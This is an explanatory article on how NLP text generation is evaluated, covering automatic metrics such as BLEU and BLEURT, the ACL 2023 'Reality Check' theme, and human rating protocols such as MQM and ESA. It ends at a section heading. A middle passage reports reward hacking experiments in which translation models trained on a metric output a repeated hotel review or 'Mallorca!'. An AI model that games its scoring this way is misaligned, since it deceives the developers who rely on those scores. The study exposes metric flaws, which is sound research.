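# Human evaluation of language-model output as a measure of progress, and the "reality check" in natural language processing

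## The "reality check" argument and the measures it questions

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computer science that builds programs to handle human language. Much of the field now works on programs that produce text, whether to translate, summarise documents, answer questions or hold conversations. Researchers need to know whether a new version of such a program writes better than the old one. They can use an automatic metric, which is a program that scores text, or a human evaluation, in which people judge or use the outputs under a stated procedure.

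Most published progress is measured with automatic metrics. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published at four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over that period. The "reality check" argument is that rising scores may overstate how much the systems have improved for the people who read their output. The name comes from the theme of ACL 2023, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

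### How scores came to stand for progress

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed the 25 papers from the 1990 conference on natural language generation (NLG) and found no structured quantitative test in any of them. The papers relied on arguments from linguistics or engineering. One, for instance, defended a way of combining two kinds of grammar by arguing that it handled dependencies between distant words better. By 2000 researchers were trying metrics, human ratings and tests of whether a text helped someone do a task, but had not settled on any of them. By 2010 researchers in the wider field expected translation papers to report BLEU scores and summarisation papers to report ROUGE scores. Human evaluation had become unusual at ACL conferences, although NLG researchers insisted on it and WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, kept using it to compare translation systems.

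The slowness of human evaluation explains a good deal of this. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out in *BLEU* (2002) that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to sort good ideas from bad ones. They offered their metric as an "understudy" to human judges. To test it, they had ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rate translations by three commercial Chinese-to-English systems and two human translators from 1 to 5. BLEU scores correlated with the English speakers' ratings at 0.99 and with the Chinese speakers' at 0.96. Each correlation rests on only five data points, one per system or translator, and the wide gap between the machines and the humans makes a high correlation fairly easy to reach. Still, BLEU ranked the two closest machines in the same order as the raters did.

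BLEU began as a stand-in for human evaluation but soon became the only evaluation in most translation papers. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. They found that 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. That second figure was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the main ACL venues other than the one that proposed them. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU to keep their results comparable with older ones, and because a one-point difference in BLEU was familiar. Reviewers also played a part. One wrote that they were "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported scores from another metric but not from BLEU.

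### What BLEU and ROUGE count

Both metrics need a reference, a human-written text with which to compare the system's output. BLEU counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Each count becomes a fraction of all the sequences of that length in the output. A reference word counts as used up once something has matched it, so an output consisting of "the" seven times, set against a reference with two instances of "the", scores 2/7 and not 7/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty for short outputs:

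BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions. BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without the penalty, a two-word output such as "of the" could score perfectly on words and word pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

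*ROUGE* (2004) is a package of measures that score a summary by counting the words, word sequences and word pairs it shares with reference summaries written by people. ROUGE leans towards recall, meaning it divides the number of matches by the total in the references, so a summary scores higher when it covers more of their content.

Suppose the reference is "The new drug lowers the risk of a stroke." One system writes "Patients who take the new medicine suffer fewer strokes", which is a faithful paraphrase. Another writes "The new drug raises the risk of a stroke", which is fluent but means the opposite of the reference. All three sentences have nine words and eight pairs of neighbouring words.

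| Output | Words shared with the reference | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 2 of 9 ("the", "new") | 1 of 8 ("the new") |
| Reversed meaning | 8 of 9 (all but "raises") | 6 of 8 (all but "drug raises" and "raises the") |

The geometric mean of the two fractions is about 0.17 for the paraphrase and 0.82 for the false sentence. Standard BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words, which lowers the paraphrase's score to zero and the false sentence's to about 0.60. ROUGE gives the same fractions for single words and pairs as those in the table, because the sentences are equally long.

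A single badly scored sentence is weak evidence against BLEU, as its designers, Papineni and colleagues, acknowledged. They noted that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They wanted the metric to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, where such errors should cancel out. This defence works if the errors affect the compared systems equally. But if one system paraphrases more freely than another, it loses points on many sentences, and the error remains in the average. BLEU does sometimes rank whole systems wrongly. For Japanese-to-English translation at WMT 2020, Marie and colleagues found that BLEU placed one system 1.1 points ahead of the next, a margin that most papers would treat as a real improvement. The metric chrF, which compares sequences of characters, reversed the order, and the human evaluation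 also ranked chrF's winner first.

A BLEU score also does not measure how good a translation is in absolute terms, since it varies with the number of reference translations. In the 2002 experiment, the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

Later metrics try to do more than match words. A learned metric is a neural model trained on past human ratings to predict how people would score a text. One example, COMET, has been the second most common metric in translation papers since 2022, behind BLEU. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to score or compare outputs in place of a person. LLM judges can work without a reference text, which has become important because, as Reiter observes, comparing a text with a human-written one makes little sense if the text may be better than the human's. Yang and colleagues found LLM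 judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, a larger share than had a human evaluation. Papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation, after adjustment for year, task and conference, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the judges are replacing people. The distinction between learned metrics and LLM judges is also unclear, and the annotators did not always agree on which was which.

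Researchers have mostly added newer methods to the old ones rather than replacing them. Readers often cannot tell what a score is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric included the quality it was meant to capture.

### Judging a text and measuring what it does

Evaluation can also be intrinsic or extrinsic, and either programs or people can do both kinds. Intrinsic evaluation assesses a text by itself, for example for grammaticality, as van Miltenburg (2023) notes in *Evaluating NLG systems*. Extrinsic evaluation measures what the text does for its user. For the sentence about the drug, raters in an intrinsic study might judge how fluent or accurate it is, while researchers in an extrinsic study might count how many patients make the right decision about their treatment after reading it.

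Human ratings are intrinsic, like every automatic metric described so far. When a person gives a summary four points out of five, the rating records their opinion of the summary, which may not match how much it would help them at work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of two decades of criticism of NLG evaluation, cites a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt of systems that generate descriptions to pick out an object. Belz and Gatt concluded that how closely a system imitates human descriptions may have nothing to do with how well people perform with its output.

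Extrinsic studies are less common than intrinsic ones. The same survey cites a 2015 estimate that about 75% of published NLG systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, a share that was growing. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of evaluations of systems built for people to work with, found an extrinsic part in 10 of 18 NLP papers but in 20 of 21 from human-computer interaction. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2025) looked for papers that measured how a system in actual use changed outcomes its users cared about, and estimated that perhaps 0.1% of the papers in the ACL's archive do so. That category is much smaller than extrinsic evaluation, which includes laboratory experiments with set tasks.

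### The ACL 2023 theme

The second call for papers from ACL 2023 (2022) went out on December 20, 2022, and announced a special track named "Reality Check". It granted that current systems perform much better than the older ones built from hand-written rules, and fail more gracefully. But it listed other kinds of brittleness for which evidence was piling up:

- poor performance on text from a domain unlike the training data
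- failure under adversarial attack, meaning inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors
- reliance on spurious patterns, both linguistic and social
- too little sensitivity to small changes that matter, such as a negation
- too much sensitivity to changes that should not matter, such as the order or wording of a prompt

The track invited work on whether reported improvements on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are meaningful. Two of its five questions asked how reliably scores on leaderboards, the public tables that rank systems, translate into improvements in real-world use and how reliably they compare competing models. The call also asked which tasks, if any, the field could claim to have solved, and whether scientific understanding had grown along with performance. The last question asked what conferences could do to improve reporting, since researchers who write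 engineering papers have an incentive to report only their most successful results, especially on commercial products.

The theme track drew 110 direct submissions. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives their acceptance rates as 26.36% for the main conference and 30.91% for Findings, its companion publication. The main conference also accepted one theme paper submitted through a separate reviewing service. Theme papers did slightly better than others at reaching the main conference and clearly better at reaching Findings, since acceptance rates across the listed tracks averaged roughly 24% and 22%. Comparing them with the report's overall rates for direct submissions, 20.73% and 18.36%, would exaggerate their success, because those rates are based on 4,559 submissions, while the counts for individual tracks add up to only 3,693.

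The programme of ACL 2023 (2023) lists six papers in the theme's oral session. In "Credible without Credit" (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023), experts judged what language models wrote about their own fields. "What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" examined claims that systems had overtaken people on tests of language understanding, and "Mind the Gap between the Application Track and the Real World" examined the gap between research on applications and actual use. "Why Aren't We NER Yet?" dealt with finding names in transcripts of spontaneous speech that contain speech-recognition errors. "On 'Scientific Debt' in NLP" called for more rigour in research on pre-training language models.

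The sixth, *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), won the Best Theme Paper Award, according to Saarland University. It found that methods for learning from cheap, error-prone labels owed their reported success to clean labels, which researchers used to choose the best version of each model. Simply training on those clean labels beat the sophisticated methods in almost all cases.

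That paper's reality check was a fairer comparison with a simple baseline that had access to the same data, and it involved no human ratings of generated text. Other papers in the theme dealt with statistical significance on leaderboards, punctuation in machine translation, and compressing models that turn questions into database queries. Human evaluation is one of several answers to the call, and it is most relevant to the question about real-world use when the system's output is text for people to read.

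### The argument in premises

The call raised questions without answering them. The argument behind it, when applied to generated text, has four steps, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

1. Automatic metrics miss qualities that people care about.
2. Researchers tune their systems to those metrics.
3. Gains in metric scores therefore exceed the real gains for people.
4. Careful human evaluation reveals the difference.

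The sentence about the drug illustrates the first premise. Gehrmann and colleagues make the general point that comparing output with a reference rewards surface similarity over meaning. How much a metric misses depends on the metric and the task, so the premise could hold for ROUGE on summaries and fail for a good learned metric on translation.

The second premise is hard to dispute in its mild form, since BLEU's designers meant developers to use it to choose among daily changes to their systems. The stronger form is that choosing this way does harm. Reiter warns in the paper on impact that researchers may raise test scores without making a system more useful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

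The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which does not follow from the other two. A metric that misses some qualities of a text can score it too high or too low. In the example, the metric overrated the false sentence and underrated the paraphrase, so it would understate the progress of systems that were learning to paraphrase well. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that weak evaluation leads to overestimates of what models can do. But *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which urges caution in reporting how NLP systems fail, points to work that found overly strong negative claims in studies of how models handle swapped synonyms. Settling whether metrics usually overstate progress requires cases in which researchers scored the same systems with the metric and with human raters, and a count of how often the metric scored them too high.

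The last premise, that people are more trustworthy than metrics, also needs testing. Gehrmann and colleagues report that human evaluations vary a great deal and that researchers rarely document them well enough for anyone to replicate the results. So if a metric and a group of raters disagree, the raters may be wrong.

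## Why a score can rise faster than quality: the theoretical case

Some of the disagreement between metrics and raters follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose every system has a true quality, meaning the average rating it would get if suitable people judged an unlimited number of its outputs. A metric's score for the system then has three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount by which the metric overrates or underrates that particular system on average. Noise comes from the luck of which items are in the test set. When researchers compare a new system with an old one, they subtract one score from the other:

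measured gain = true gain + (bias of new system − bias of old system) + noise

If the metric overrates both systems equally, the biases cancel. But suppose the true gain is 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the metric overrates the new system by 3 points more than the old one. The measured gain will then centre on 4. Suppose also that the difference between the two systems' scores on a single item has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 test items, the researchers would typically report a gain of 4, give or take 3.9, a range that includes the true value. With 10,000 items, they would report 4, give or take 0.4. The larger test set removes most of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, so the researchers become more confident in an estimate that is 3 points too high.

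The bias could just as well be −3, in which case a real improvement would look like a loss of 2 points. Scores can rise faster than quality only if something makes the bias favour newer systems.

Biases of this kind are large enough to measure. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) examined XCOMET, the learned metric that did best in WMT's 2023 comparison of metrics. They used Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems. Experts had marked the errors in these translations under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a protocol that penalizes each error by type and severity, so scores closer to zero are better. They fitted one curve to convert XCOMET scores into expected MQM scores for all systems, then compared each system's converted average with its actual one. The curve underrated the best system by 0.8 points and overrated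 the worst by 2.0, and XCOMET itself ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th.

In this case the bias understated the difference between the best and worst systems, which were 4.5 points apart in the experts' scores but only 1.7 apart in the converted scores. Any imperfect metric would narrow the gap somewhat, because predictions from a single curve tend towards the average.

### What a score is supposed to measure

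Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as personality. Translation quality is also a construct. The 2026 paper *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes two basic checks from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). Different measures of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). A translation metric would fail both checks if it tracked sentence length more closely than it tracked other measures of translation quality.

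Poor construct validity appears as bias in the equation above when it affects systems unequally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Significance tests account for noise but not for poor validity, so a gain of 4 points that is three-quarters bias can easily pass one.

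### How tuning adds to the bias

Suppose a team builds many variants of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner will probably be better than the average variant, but it will probably also have a more favourable bias, since both raise the score. If quality and bias vary independently among the variants and follow normal distributions, and noise is negligible, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from bias is

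share = σ_B² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

where σ_Q and σ_B are the standard deviations of quality and bias. If the two vary equally, half of the lead is bias. If the variants differ only half as much in quality as in bias, the share rises to 80%. This gives the reality-check argument the direction it needs, because selection by score favours variants that the metric overrates. A fresh test set would expose a variant that won through lucky noise, but one that won through bias would keep its advantage. The selected system is still better than average in this example, by less than its score suggests.

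Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found this mixture of real and apparent gains in an experiment on training data. They trained four versions of a small language model to translate, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and each of the other three used examples that a different learned metric had scored highly. For English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its best score to the version trained on examples selected with that metric. BLEU, which was not used to select the data, was also higher for all three versions than for the random-sample version. Selecting the data therefore probably did improve the translations, but the three metrics could not show which selection was best. The distortion was stronger in systems that used a metric to choose among candidate translations.

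A team can also train a system directly on a metric. Yan, Wang and colleagues did this in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (ACL 2023) to expose the weaknesses of six metrics. They first trained translation models in the usual way on human translations. Then they had each model produce several candidate translations of a sentence, scored the candidates with one metric, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

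BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. When Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on it, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The model had learned to write hotel reviews. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced the same German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff 689 times, and a copy that differed by one capital letter another 386 times. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

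Yan and colleagues traced the content to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, partly derived from the same sort of text, had the same imbalance. Another metric, BARTScore, gives higher scores to text that a language model assigns higher probability. Training a German-to-English model to score well on BARTScore led it to produce "Mallorca!" over and over.

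This is an extreme case. The researchers pushed the model until BLEURT reached its peak, and most of the other metrics were more robust. Training on COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, though good paraphrases could explain part of that drop. Training on BLEURT and a second metric together stopped the repetition. But Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings and looked for failures only where metrics disagreed, so they would have missed any flaw that all six metrics shared. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports several kinds of flaw in a newer metric, MetricX, that also lead to reward hacking, in which a model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

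### When a biased metric beats unbiased raters

The equation also applies to human ratings. Wei and Jia (2021) point out in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that human ratings may be right on average but still very noisy when there are few of them. A metric with a small bias and little noise can then identify the better system more often than the raters do.

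For illustration, suppose the new system is truly better by 1 point. Individual human ratings are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the metric has a standard error of 0.2, as in the example with 10,000 test items.

| Method | Expected result | Chance of picking the worse system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human ratings per system | +1 | 39% |
| 1,000 human ratings per system | +1 | 19% |
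| 10,000 human ratings per system | +1 | 0.2% |
| Metric with a bias of −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.6% |
| Metric with a bias of −3 | −2 | almost 100% |
| Metric with a bias of +3 | +4 | almost 0% |

Wei and Jia estimated the real quantities from four years of WMT data, covering 261 systems that translated into English and 1,324 pairs of these systems. Raters had scored the translations from 0 to 100. Wei and Jia repeatedly drew random samples from these ratings to estimate how often a smaller human evaluation would have picked the wrong system. BERTScore, a metric that compares word meanings as represented by a neural model, was as accurate as about 600 human ratings per system. It still disagreed with the full human evaluation on about 10% of pairs, and most of that error was bias. Unlimited test items would have improved the metrics' accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

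They also calculated that reliably detecting a true difference of 1 point would take at least 10,000 human ratings, even if every rater gave each translation its exact average score. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT 2019 were less than 3 points apart, so an affordable human evaluation can't reliably make many of the comparisons researchers care about.

Metrics did much worse on summaries. ROUGE disagreed with the experts on about 30% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems, and nearly all of that disagreement was due to bias.

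Wei and Jia asked which of two systems is better, whereas the reality-check argument is about how much better. The metric in the last row of the table ranks the two systems correctly but exaggerates the gap fourfold, so both sides could be correct about the same metric. Their case for the metric is strongest when comparing two similar versions of one system, with few ratings and neither version tuned to the metric, because the biases should then nearly cancel. Raters are the safer choice when there are thousands of ratings, the systems work in different ways, or developers have optimised one of them for the metric. The figure of 600 ratings comes from systems built between 2016 and 2019, and BERTScore was still new in 2021, so developers had little chance to tune for it. The figure could be far lower for systems trained on BERTScore.

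The comparison also assumes that the raters are unbiased. Wei and Jia treat the average opinion of WMT's raters, a mix of crowd workers and researchers, as the truth, though they acknowledge that professional linguists score translations differently. If raters as a group overrate fluent but inaccurate text, more ratings will not correct the bias. Researchers can also use metric scores to reduce the noise in a small set of human ratings.

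### Scores above the human baseline

A claim that a system is "superhuman" also compares two scores, the system's and a human one, and the same errors can affect either. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers arrived at the human scores, focusing on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of language understanding, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. These tests mark answers against a key, so they do not involve generated text such as summaries or translations.

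At the time, the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard. Those were specialised systems from before 2023, and ChatGPT, then new, scored below both them and people. The flaws in the comparison remain relevant even though the scores are out of date.

On seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test set. In Word-in-Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they answered 300 of 1,400 items. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they answered 100 of 3,245. Testing people on a random subset adds noise without necessarily adding bias. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%, but that 3.4-point gap is smaller than the human score's margin of error, which is about 6 points either way.

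Other flaws probably did lower the human scores. Workers on one reading task, ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the pay on another, MultiRC, is unknown. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have led to careless answers, though they did not test this. Poor pay cannot explain the BoolQ result, since those workers earned $23.75 an hour.

The answer keys also contained mistakes. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. For one MultiRC question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Careful people lose points on such items, while a system trained on data from the same source may gain points by learning that source's quirks.

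In a small experiment, Tedeschi and colleagues gave six Word-in-Context items to 25 people at a language technology conference. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three of them. Six items are weak evidence about the whole test, but Nangia and Bowman found supporting evidence in a study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When they kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, human scores improved relative to the systems' scores by more than 3 points on average.

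Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that no real evidence showed superhuman performance, and added that nobody had shown people to be better either. Human baselines are still poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that combine images and text and found human baselines for 49, only one of which had a stated time limit for the people tested.

### One correct answer and sixteen

An accurate score can still measure something other than what its readers need. Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who relies on a model every day also needs to know whether it will be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, about half involving an image, arranged them in 136 families of four close variants, and gave each question to 18 models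 six times.

Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four for each of the four questions in a family. For each question, they divide the number of ways to choose four correct answers from the six tries by 15, the number of ways to choose any four. They then multiply the four results. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 tries on a family has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%.

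The five most consistent models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on particular questions.

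These figures do not show that people are more dependable than the models. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the top models' single-try scores, and nobody tested people on repeated tries or on the variants. The selection of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed and that at least three of four people had solved. Before they applied the second condition, people's accuracy was 80.3%. Misperceived images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about the reliability of written text.

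Single-try accuracy makes models look more dependable than they are, but it can also understate progress. Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, it rose 7.7 points, from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the chance of 16 correct answers in a row rose 24 points, from 49.7% to 73.7%.

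## Experiments on rating methods: what raters are asked to do

The reality-check argument relies on human judgement to correct automatic scores, which works only if the judgements depend more on the text than on how researchers collect them. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the higher-rated system depended on the rating method. Two systems, BRIO and GPT-3, summarised the same football report. Raters who scored the summaries against the report on a scale of 1 to 5 rated GPT-3's higher, by 4.00 to 3.33. When raters instead checked each summary for nine facts taken from a human-written one, they found seven in BRIO's and three in GPT-3's.

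A protocol is the full procedure of a human evaluation, including the items, the instructions, the answer format, the raters and the analysis. In common protocols, raters give an overall score, choose between outputs, mark errors or check facts.

### Scores and comparisons

On a rating scale, the rater picks one of a few labelled levels. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a scale from 0 to 6 for translations. The rater reads a segment of one or more sentences next to its source. A 6 means that the meaning and grammar are perfect, and a 4 means that most of the meaning survives, perhaps with some grammar mistakes. A 2 means that significant parts are missing, and a 0 means that almost none of the meaning survives.

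In direct assessment, the rater gives a score on a continuous scale, usually from 0 to 100. WMT adopted this protocol in 2017. Its organisers also standardise each rater's scores so that strict raters do not put the systems they judge at a disadvantage. In 2022 they added fuller descriptions to the scale, and agreement between raters rose.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and says which is better. WMT used a version of this from 2008 to 2016, in which raters ranked several translations. Ranking took less effort than scoring meaning and fluency separately, and raters agreed more often, as Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recount in *Error Span Annotation*. But raters can prefer one output to another even when both are bad. A system's win rate also depends on how strong its opponents are, so researchers usually convert the results into scores with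 a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry.

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, describe a public leaderboard that automatically sends submitted outputs to crowd workers for rating. Their seven principles are that an evaluation should measure something useful in applications, give largely the same result when repeated, be easy to interpret, state its uncertainty, produce an absolute score, accept new systems at any time and extend to new tasks. They preferred absolute scores because a new system would otherwise be hard to compare with all those already on the leaderboard.

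They also tested some of the finer choices on one system's answers to 360 questions. Crowd workers judged the answers on three different weekdays, once with a yes-or-no response and once with five levels of agreement. Neither the response format nor the choice between averaging and majority vote made much difference. Collecting one rating on each of many answers gave steadier results than collecting three ratings on each of a third as many. The experiment tested only the stability of the results, not their construct validity.

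### Marking errors and checking facts

Under MQM, the rater highlights each error in a translation and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, but never gives a score. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, and minor if readers would notice it without being misled. The rater marks personal preferences as neutral.

The researchers then turn the marks into a penalty. In the scheme that Freitag and colleagues proposed, a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. Neutral marks add nothing. Raters mark at most the five worst errors in each segment, and a segment too garbled to mark up gets 25 points. A system's score is its average penalty, so lower is better.

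These weights differ from those in the general MQM standard, which recommends 10 points for a major error and 100 for a "critical" one, a level that Freitag and colleagues dropped as too subjective. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. Kocmi and colleagues later found some independent support for a weight of 5. When raters both marked errors and gave an overall score, a weight of 4.8 for major errors best predicted the overall scores.

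Those raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which combines error marking with direct assessment. The rater highlights errors and labels each one major or minor, but doesn't classify them by type. The rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The interface labels 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most and 100 as perfect. Researchers rank systems by the rater's score rather than by a formula.

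To evaluate summaries, researchers can also break a human-written reference summary into small facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian". Raters check whether each fact appears in the system's summary, and the score is the share of facts they find.

Suppose a patient leaflet says, in its original language, "Take one tablet each morning with food. Do not drive for two hours afterwards." Translation A reads "Take one tablet each morning without food. Do not drive for two hours afterwards." Translation B reads "Take one tablet at each morning with the food. Not drive for two hours after it." A has one major error, and B has four minor ones. In the table, the scores on the 0–6 scale and under ESA are plausible examples, and the other results follow from the rules.

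| Protocol | Translation A | Translation B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 6 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| MQM penalty | 5 | 4 | B |
| MQM penalty, fluency errors only | 0 | 4 | A |
| ESA score | 40 | 65 | B |
| Pairwise, "Which reads better?" | Wins | Loses | A |
| List of four facts | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | B |

The MQM result depends on how errors are weighted and counted. With the standard's weight of 10, B would win by 6 points instead of 1. B could never lose more than 5 points for minor errors alone, however many more clumsy phrases it contained, because raters stop after marking five errors.

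Kocmi and colleagues also point out that the error penalty depends on the length of the segment. A segment with two major errors has a penalty of 10, but if the source and the translation were both duplicated, the penalty would be 20 for a translation of the same quality. Their tutorial for ESA raters includes a correct but stilted translation, which would get a perfect score from a formula that counted only marked errors. Raters should mark no errors in it but still score it at about 70.

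### Professionals, crowds and MQM

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on news translations from WMT 2020. They used ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. Humans produced five of the twenty sets, and machines produced the rest. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM, and three of the six marked each segment. Another six professionals and a group of crowd workers used the 0–6 scale.

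The table gives the rank of four sets of translations under each method. WMT had ranked only nine of the ten Chinese-to-English sets, so the human translation in the third row originally came last.

| Translations | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO system, English to German | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
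| Human translation, Chinese to English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| DiDi system, Chinese to English | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The WMT and MQM ratings differed in both raters and protocol. WMT used crowd workers for Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The crowd workers compared each translation with a human-written reference rather than with the Chinese source. WMT also collected less than one usable rating per segment on average.

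The professionals who used the 0–6 scale ranked the systems as the MQM raters did, except for one swap between neighbouring German systems and one tie in Chinese. Marking errors instead of picking a level therefore explains little of the new ranking, and the choice of raters probably explains much more.

Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still better at separating systems of similar quality. Their example is two Chinese-to-English systems, DiDi and Tencent, that are only 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale but further apart under MQM. But the two methods use different units. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap is about 9% on the 0–6 scale and 12% under MQM, a modest improvement.

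The clearer benefit of scoring errors by type is that it shows which kinds of mistakes translations contain, which an overall score does not. For English to German, machine translations lost 1.29 points per segment for mistranslations, while human translations lost 0.30. Human translations lost more for added content, at 0.07 points against 0.03, perhaps because the translators added words to make the text flow.

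### Cheaper error marking

MQM needs trained experts, who can cost twice as much as other translators. Kocmi and colleagues tested whether ESA could do the same job with less-trained raters. They used 207 translated English-to-German segments from each of 12 systems and one human translator. Eight bilingual raters used ESA and ten experienced professionals used MQM. The median time per segment, averaged across raters, was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM.

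Kocmi and colleagues judged the rankings against an earlier, more thorough set of MQM ratings from WMT. Both groups put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as those ratings. ESA therefore matched MQM at ranking systems, at least for this language pair and these raters.

The researchers also replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM raters. But MQM raters highlighted the random words 76% of the time, and ESA raters only 56%. Some ESA raters evidently lowered the score without marking the reason, so ESA scores are more dependable than ESA highlights.

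Error counts depend heavily on the raters. The MQM raters in this experiment marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's earlier MQM raters had marked 3.37. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar difference with ESA on English-to-Russian translations. WMT's raters marked 0.65 errors per segment, while raters whom Popov and colleagues recruited marked 3.34 under nearly the same procedure. An error count from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for a system evaluated in another.

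Popov and colleagues also proposed their own protocol, RATE, in which professional translators mark errors on five levels of severity and then score accuracy and fluency separately. The Dubformer system scored higher than the human translation on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) but lower on fluency (84.1 to 87.1). The two scores averaged 83.9 for both translations, so reporting only the average would have hidden these differences. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis with a similar result for summaries. It found almost no correlation between how well a summary was written and how much of the source it covered.

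RATE also separated the systems into more groups than ESA did, but this is weaker evidence for the protocol because each protocol had different raters. Those using RATE were the most qualified and spent the most time, a median of 6.3 minutes per segment. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need the same people to use every protocol.

### Side-by-side views and second passes

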